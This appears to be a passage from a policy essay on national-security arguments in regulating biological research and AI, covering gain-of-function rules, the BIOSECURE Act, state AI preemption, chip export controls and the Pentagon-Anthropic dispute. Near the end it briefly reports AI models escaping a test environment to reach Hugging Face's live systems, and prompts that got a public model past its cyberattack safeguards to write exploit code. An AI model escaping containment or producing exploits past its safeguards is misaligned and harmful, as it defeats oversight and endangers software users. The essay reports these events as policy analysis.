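The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence. European Union rules require one to export certain dangerous viruses and the know-how for producing them. Dutch officials decided that sending the final manuscript to *Science*, which is based in Washington, was an export of that know-how. Fouchier first said he would publish without permission, which could have meant up to six years in prison. He applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence within days.

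Erasmus then went to court, arguing that it had never needed a licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges read both exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons, and they held that Fouchier's work was not basic research because it had a practical aim. On that reasoning, much medical research would need a licence before publication. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission.

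In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the American encryption rules had also ended without a decision on the main question. The Dutch government established for a time that it could use export law to control a journal article, but it withheld no information, because it approved the export and *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

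### Paying for the research

The wider argument was about gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Critics worry about research of this kind that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. GAO (2026), the auditing office of Congress, notes that experts still disagree about how to name and define this research.

In 2014 several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, made the escape of a pathogen seem more likely. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to resume.

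Estimates of the danger differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had based their estimate on the record of infections across American high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the estimated benefits of his laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinating the staff. His method assumes that the precautions do not fail together, but one careless or badly trained worker could defeat several at once. An average across many laboratories may, though, overstate the risk at a very careful one.

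The first Trump administration ended the pause in 2017 with a framework described in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Funding could resume if a health department panel first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. By early 2023, NIH had sent the panel only three projects. Critics took the low number as proof that the agency was avoiding review, but it could also mean that few projects met the framework's narrow definition.

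The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received NIH money, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. The question remains unsettled, but because of it, many members of Congress concluded that scientists could not be left to judge the risks of their own research.

The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the list of germs, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell which rules applied to other risky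 work during that period. The new policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### The 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the research could also seriously harm society. Earlier policies mostly required extra review. The ban covers any pathogen rather than a fixed list. A single new review body must check projects that come close to the definition of banned research before an agency can fund them. Projects critical to national security can get a faster review, within 30 days, but they are not exempt from the ban.

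A scientist who realises that a project may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The scientist and the university can lose their federal grants for failing to recognise and report such work, and can be barred from new life-sciences funding for up to five years. Universities must also accept that following the policy is "material" to the government's payments. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for several times the money it paid out.

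NIH's director made the security case for the ban in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describing the banned work as research that "can significantly endanger American lives". The case for dropping the list of germs is reasonable, because a scientist could make a germ dangerous that nobody had thought to include. Some scientists want to forbid a few experiments outright because a rare accident could kill far more people than the research would ever save.

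Many microbiologists accept that some experiments are too risky but object to the way the policy defines them. Its definition of serious harm includes trade losses and the release of hazardous information. The main text bans dangerous research "in any circumstance", yet a footnote directs officials to weigh its possible medical benefits. A university that cannot tell which experiments are banned, and could lose five years of funding for allowing one, has good reason to turn down useful work that might be banned.

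Even some supporters of strict rules share this concern. Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter control since the bird flu dispute, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should spend money on safer facilities and better training instead.

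The 40 projects that NIH suspended under the 2025 order are the best evidence that vague rules stop useful work. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat, and some involved antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Those projects were unlikely to start a pandemic. But officials chose which projects to suspend before the 2026 policy existed, and the review body might let many of them resume. Under the policy, reviewers are also supposed to ignore outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, which would help if they do so consistently.

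Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance by 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH, and the flagged projects were still on hold. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

The ban does not apply to companies or universities that take no federal money, because stopping them would require a new law. It generally allows purely computational work, although a new group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. Foreign governments can still pay for the same experiments. A ban on American funding reduces the number of laboratories where an accident could happen, but some of the work may move to places with weaker precautions,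 and both effects would be very hard to measure.

### The BIOSECURE Act

While the government was tightening control of research, Congress was trying to remove Chinese companies from American biotechnology. In September 2024 the House passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act that named five of them. BGI, MGI and MGI's American subsidiary Complete Genomics worked in gene sequencing (reading DNA). WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics developed and manufactured medicines for drug companies.

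Supporters feared that the sequencing companies could pass Americans' genetic data to the Chinese government, because Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. In 2021 Reuters reported that BGI had worked with the Chinese military on research into prenatal tests. BGI denied sharing patients' data with the military. Supporters' concerns about the WuXi companies were mostly dependence and trade secrets. American intelligence officials reportedly told senators in 2024 that WuXi AppTec had given a client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without permission, which the company denied. The officials gave their evidence in private, so outsiders could not assess it.

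Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that Congress was punishing companies by name without a proper investigation. WuXi Biologics was planning a factory in his district. The bill stalled in the Senate, and Congress passed a revised version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

The final act names no companies itself, but covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which included BGI and MGI when the act passed, and any others that the White House budget office adds. The office must publish its list by 18 December 2026. Once the purchasing rules are in place, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a listed company, or hire a contractor that would use them to do the government's work. Universities and companies may not spend federal grants on them either. Existing contracts can generally continue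 for five years, and private customers can still buy from listed companies with their own money.

The act is an imprecise way to protect genetic data. A company that analyses samples for a hospital receives the data, but a sequencing machine in an American laboratory doesn't have to send data to its manufacturer. A Justice Department rule already restricts the transfer of Americans' bulk genetic data to China, whoever made the machine. The argument about dependence is stronger, because China could cut off drug ingredients or manufacturing in a crisis. In a 2024 survey by BIO, the American biotechnology industry's main trade group, 79% of the companies that replied had at least one contract with a Chinese-owned or China-based supplier. BIO warned that switching could take up to eight years.

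Illumina, the American company that dominates the market for sequencing machines, stands to gain most from the loss of BGI and MGI, which sell cheaper ones. Two years before the House vote, it had agreed to pay Complete Genomics $325 million to settle patent disputes. Trade conflict with China has also hurt Illumina, which China temporarily barred from selling sequencers there in retaliation during an earlier dispute. In drug manufacturing, the likely winners include Lonza of Switzerland, Samsung Biologics of South Korea and Fujifilm of Japan, so much of the business may go to other foreign companies. The bill had some effect before Congress passed it. WuXi AppTec agreed in December 2024 to sell its American and British cell- and gene-therapy business, although its total sales still grew in 2025.

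In October 2026 the government went further under other laws, barring imports from BGI, BGI Genomics and MGI over alleged links to forced labour in Xinjiang (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*). BGI denied the allegation. The import ban also affects private buyers, so it may help Illumina more than the BIOSECURE Act does, even though its legal basis is not national security.

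That month the Treasury also proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed them partly on the grounds that American laboratories "go empty" while money flows to China (*New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). He presented this argument for protecting an industry alongside one about secure medical supplies. The proposal would not stop Western drug companies from licensing medicines that Chinese companies have invented, according to Liu's *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026). American investors, however, would find it harder to fund those Chinese companies.

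## Security arguments against AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

Companies and officials have often used security arguments to oppose rules on AI, whereas American officials used them to impose rules on biological research. Like the Defense Department's defence of AT&T in 1953, the argument against AI rules is a blocking claim, but it covers a whole industry and extends to laws not yet passed.

### The race with China

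People who oppose AI regulation on security grounds expect AI to matter in war. They think the country with the best models will find flaws in an enemy's software first, analyse intelligence faster and plan operations better. Some also believe an early leader could use its AI to extend its lead. Safety tests, audits and paperwork take up American developers' time, and opponents of regulation don't expect China to wait. They conclude that a rule meant to protect Americans could leave them weaker against a hostile state.

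In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. At another Senate hearing two years later, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Ted Cruz, who chaired that hearing, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

In March 2025, companies sent the White House advice on a planned AI strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law professor's critique of the race argument, quotes the main passages. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could harm both the economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable ("frontier")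 models and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. OpenAI also argued on security grounds that companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work, an issue that has little to do with safety rules.

Officials made similar arguments. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same to its own. The next month in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces.

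### Attempts to stop state laws

The first big test of these arguments came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill partly because it thought the federal government should handle rules that affected national security. Many other opponents worried more about the bill's effect on start-ups and freely shared models.

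Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, and so might miss dangerous smaller ones. He also disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Opponents of state laws then turned to preemption, which means using federal law to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers these efforts from December 2025 onward. None had produced a statute by the end of November 2026.

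| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a tax and spending bill | Passed the House; the Senate removed it in July |
| November 2025 | Plan to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation act | Left out of the final act |
| December 2025 | Executive order directing lawsuits against state laws | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No law passed |
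| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year ban on state rules for developing models | No law passed; led to a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules already override some state laws | Opened for public comment |

The ten-year ban on state AI laws came closest to passing. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI race. By the time it reached the Senate floor, negotiators had cut it to five years. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws the measure would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles. Few of those laws could have affected military power. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think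 tank.

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. His December order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order presents AI as a race with adversaries, but the legal grounds it names are mainly interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules. The task force therefore cannot win a case just by showing that a state law helps China.

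Colorado did weaken its AI law. The original 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with one based mostly on notifying people. But Colorado had delayed the original act in 2025 after complaints from local businesses, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already under way.

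Other states kept legislating. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, and Illinois legislators approved another in May 2026. California and New York also passed rules for companion chatbots. The White House had pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). By June, though, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do.

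In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard and letting states keep stricter laws. That version would deny the industry much of what it had wanted from preemption, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

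### Security, money and the cost of compliance

The industry's most common complaint about state laws is that a company selling the same product in 50 states could have to follow 50 sets of rules. Companies would want federal preemption for this reason even if they had no rivals in China or elsewhere abroad. Many in the industry have favoured preemption on these grounds, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

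The influence of money is harder to separate from that of the security argument, because donors paid to spread the argument. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. A legislator who changed position after the group's advertisements might have feared China, the group's money or both. In early 2026, however, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

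The Senate vote is the best evidence that the security argument could achieve little in Congress. Senators rejected the ban almost unanimously, despite fear of China, industry lobbying and complaints about compliance costs. Republican governors defended their states' powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would block laws protecting children and musicians. The vote came before Leading the Future existed, so it does not show what that group's money could do. Even so, Congress passed no preemption law in the 16 months after the vote.

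The argument has had more effect on the executive branch, where a few officials make the decisions. Trump used it to justify the December order, and in May 2026 he withdrew a draft order on testing AI models over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness.

### Abiri's three premises

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that the case for it depends on three false assumptions: that the lead it produces will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

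His evidence against a lasting lead is strong. On a website where people compare answers from unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Part of the MMLU narrowing was inevitable because the best models were approaching full marks.

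More recent evidence also points to a short lead. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) places five Chinese model families at or near the frontier. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, Chinese models' share of use rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Some of that rise is due to price, since the Chinese models are cheap and anyone can download them.

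Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only about 50 organisations. The American lead in the abilities that matter most to security may therefore be longer than it appears in public rankings, though nothing indicates that it would last many years.

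Abiri is less convincing on how much rules burden companies, because most of his examples come from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, and those firms won approval 40% faster, but they had chosen to take part. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. Drug companies can plan around a ten-month review, but the same wait for an AI model could use up the American lead. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites a study estimating that American banking reforms cost more than $50 billion a year.

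China's own rules are better evidence, because Beijing was reviewing models before release during the same years in which its companies caught up. Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the filing. Baidu's first chatbot waited about six months, but Abiri reports that most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

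This disproves the claim that China does not regulate AI, but it does not show that China would delay a militarily useful model for safety reasons. The assessments mostly concern political content, and the 2023 rules do not cover models that companies or laboratories develop but do not offer to the public. Regulators also dropped a broader licensing requirement from their draft, partly to help the industry.

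In the United States, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and American companies have kept releasing stronger models. But the law mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents, so their progress under it is weak evidence of how much mandatory testing would burden them.

On the third premise, Abiri argues that unregulated AI makes propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and may eventually produce systems nobody can control. His case on propaganda is the weakest, because a foreign government can use models that American law does not reach. The danger from the developers themselves, with no enemy involved, is easier to demonstrate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing with some safeguards reduced had escaped their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A check just before release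 might have come too late, because the escape happened during testing.

Abiri's own evidence supports the best reply to him. If the American lead is only a few months, a delay of a few months could lose it. If Chinese developers can soon publish an equally dangerous model, American safety rules protect Americans only until then. Abiri concedes that even a year's superiority might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its infrastructure or make a decisive military advance. Mythos makes this less remote, because whoever has such a model first can repair their own software before rivals get one. American intelligence officials valued delay for similar reasons in the 1990s, when they knew they could not stop encryption from spreading.

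That reply is a good argument against long reviews, but a weaker one against short reviews or against rules that make companies protect their models from theft, since those rules would help preserve the lead. A head start in finding software flaws also does little for defense unless developers share the model, or the flaws it finds, with the people who run vulnerable systems.

### Security as a reason for oversight

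Officials had used national security to justify AI rules before. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Mythos and similar models reopened the question. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, some in the administration feared that advanced models would greatly accelerate cyberattacks, while others wanted to avoid safety reviews that might stifle innovation. Trump signed a compromise executive order on 2 June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called it a minor win for the industry because the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

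The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also help choose these partners, who can look for flaws in their own systems before the model becomes widely available.

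Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Later that month, the government nevertheless used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. The tests cover cyberattacks, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon. Officials shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge the scheme.

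The order does not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that the scheme would exclude these models. Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from its testing, according to *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026).

One practical reason for the exclusion is that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards or retrain it, so a test of the original may soon be out of date. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), Burak Oktenli adds that reviews would favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and that China would gain if American open models were released more slowly. He also notes that hospitals, utilities and government agencies can run such models on their own computers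 without sending sensitive data to a supplier.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so a test can prevent harm only if it happens before release. A voluntary scheme would have done little about Chinese developers. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said of winning Washington's favour, "China doesn't care about that." American officials can still download and test a Chinese model once it is public, as the Commerce Department did with DeepSeek's in 2025. Excluding open-weight models from the scheme therefore matters most for American open-weight developers, who avoid a review that their closed competitors are under pressure to accept. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by TechCentral.ie that a voluntary scheme covering only closed models "concentrates the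 uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Officials said in August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models after all (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

Some people who had made the race argument also changed their minds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that American laboratories could not slow down because China would not. In June 2026 he endorsed mandatory testing and giving the government power to block unsafe releases. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a narrower power to restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), officials would have to justify such an order at a hearing if the developer challenged it, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

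### The European exemption

The European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024, but its governments kept some military, defence and national-security uses outside it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for those purposes, whether by a private contractor or an intelligence service. Even the Act's outright bans don't apply to these systems, including the ban on building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

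The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, exempted only military systems. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, added an exemption for national security to their joint position in December 2022. France was especially insistent on it, according to minutes of closed meetings obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe. The European Parliament's version, in June 2023, still exempted only military uses. But the law needed the governments' approval, and the Parliament had other priorities, including limits on police use of facial recognition. The Parliament accepted the national-security exemption in the final talks in December 2023.

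Critics say the exemption conflicts with a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Privacy International, a campaign group, had challenged British orders that made telephone and internet companies give intelligence agencies bulk records of their customers' communications. Britain argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The court rejected this argument, holding that a national-security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law, and that these orders imposed duties on companies that EU law already regulated. The critics say governments should therefore have to show that each exception is necessary, instead of exempting the whole field in advance.

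The conflict is narrower than critics suggest. The court was interpreting an existing privacy law, and legislators can give a new law a narrower scope. The court also accepted that the privacy law did not cover a state's own activities when they placed no duties on communications companies. The hardest case would be a private company that runs an AI system for an intelligence service, because the court's reasoning depended partly on who was handling the data, while Article 2(3) depends only on the purpose. EU data-protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, might still apply to that company.

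Defenders of the exemption argue that documenting an intelligence system for regulators could reveal what an agency can detect. They add that the laws of war are a better guide to military AI than a product-safety law, and that national courts and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what intelligence services may do. The exemption also covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a supplier that sells the same system to the police has to comply with the Act.

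These are good reasons to keep some information secret but weaker reasons to lift the bans, since an agency could obey a ban without publishing anything about its systems. Under the Act, police forces already register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, and governments could have asked for similar treatment for their intelligence services. Instead, each government largely decides for itself what counts as national security, and people under surveillance will seldom learn enough to challenge that decision.

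## Export controls and procurement bans on AI, 2022 to 2026

Security arguments did little to stop American states from regulating AI, but the federal government used them more successfully to restrict AI itself. From 2022 it limited sales of AI chips to China. In 2026 it banned one company's models from military work and then, for 18 days, barred foreign nationals from using that company's newest models. The executive branch did all of this under existing law, without needing a vote in Congress.

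### Chips for China

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Encryption software could be sent abroad in seconds, but chips are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones. In 2022 the American company Nvidia designed most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured them, and only ASML of the Netherlands sold the machines that print the finest circuits. A buyer blocked by the US government therefore could not easily get such chips from another supplier.

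On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also covered some chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The department said China could use such chips to develop weapons and expand surveillance. Weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the policy, officials also wanted to slow China's progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

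Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits, and officials then moved the limits.

| Nvidia chip | What it was | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | The leading AI chips of 2022 | Licence required from 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Versions with slower links between chips | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | A version with much less processing power | Legal without a licence until April 2025; approvals resumed that summer |
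| H200 | An improved H100, more than six times as fast as the H20 at AI calculations | Trump announced approvals in December 2025 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training the model behind its January 2025 success on 2,048 H800 chips. For its first year, the American ban allowed sales of these chips to China, although they were nearly as good as the best. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that a strict chip ban would fail.

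In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. The new rule required a licence for advanced chips and for the weights (trained parameters) of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it gave 18 close allies preferential access, almost shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. Some allies objected to being in the capped group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Officials promised a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale, but Woodward and Rogoyski found that none had followed.

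The new administration was stricter with China at first. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Officials argued that the sales would help national security because Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. The payments are harder to explain on security grounds, since they don't make the chips any less useful to China's armed forces.

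### What the chip controls achieved

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Brookings reports that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency partly because they have limited access to large-scale computing, but also because of a shortage of capital and Beijing's own priorities.

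Chinese models also still trail in some abilities that matter to security. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in one. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. A chip shortage may partly explain the gap, but the tests cannot separate its effect from those of differences in data, skill or timing.

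Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired. They point out that the overall gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening, and argue that the controls pushed China into building a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. The narrowing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the gap might have closed faster without controls. Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence. After Washington approved limited sales of the chip, Chinese officials discouraged their own laboratories from buying it because they wanted them to buy Chinese chips, even though those were worse.

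China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. But the controls gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the later approvals did not automatically bring those customers back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms and a fast-growing grey market were also weakening the controls. On this evidence, the controls probably reduced Chinese laboratories' computing power for several years but also helped Nvidia's future competitors.

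### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department had defended AT&T and Qualcomm because it depended on them, but in 2026 it made a security claim against one of its own suppliers.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (retitled Secretary of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days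 later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, passed in 2018, refers more broadly to "any person".

Anthropic won its challenge to the designation under the first law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation in March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her as calling the department's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", because the evidence showed that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She also held that the department had not shown that a supplier who insists on usage limits might later commit sabotage.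 Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation unlawful in August.

The challenge under the 2018 law failed. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2 to 1 that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that day that Anthropic was considering its options.

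The department's best argument is that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces do. Its fear of sabotage also has some basis, because the supplier trains each new version of a model and could make it refuse a task commanders were counting on. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a dissatisfied customer can stop buying. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), he told the court that Hegseth had a legal duty to try less intrusive measures, and that the government normally reserved the label for companies from countries it considers adversaries. The company also argued that the principle affected every contractor whose views the government dislikes. The technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors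 unsure what might count as a risk.

The department could have obtained a model without Anthropic's limits by buying from another company. The designation went further and restricted what other companies could use for military work, which protects the department only if Claude is unreliable. It also showed other AI companies what they could lose by refusing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with the security agencies.

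### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June. On 12 June, according to a person familiar with Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

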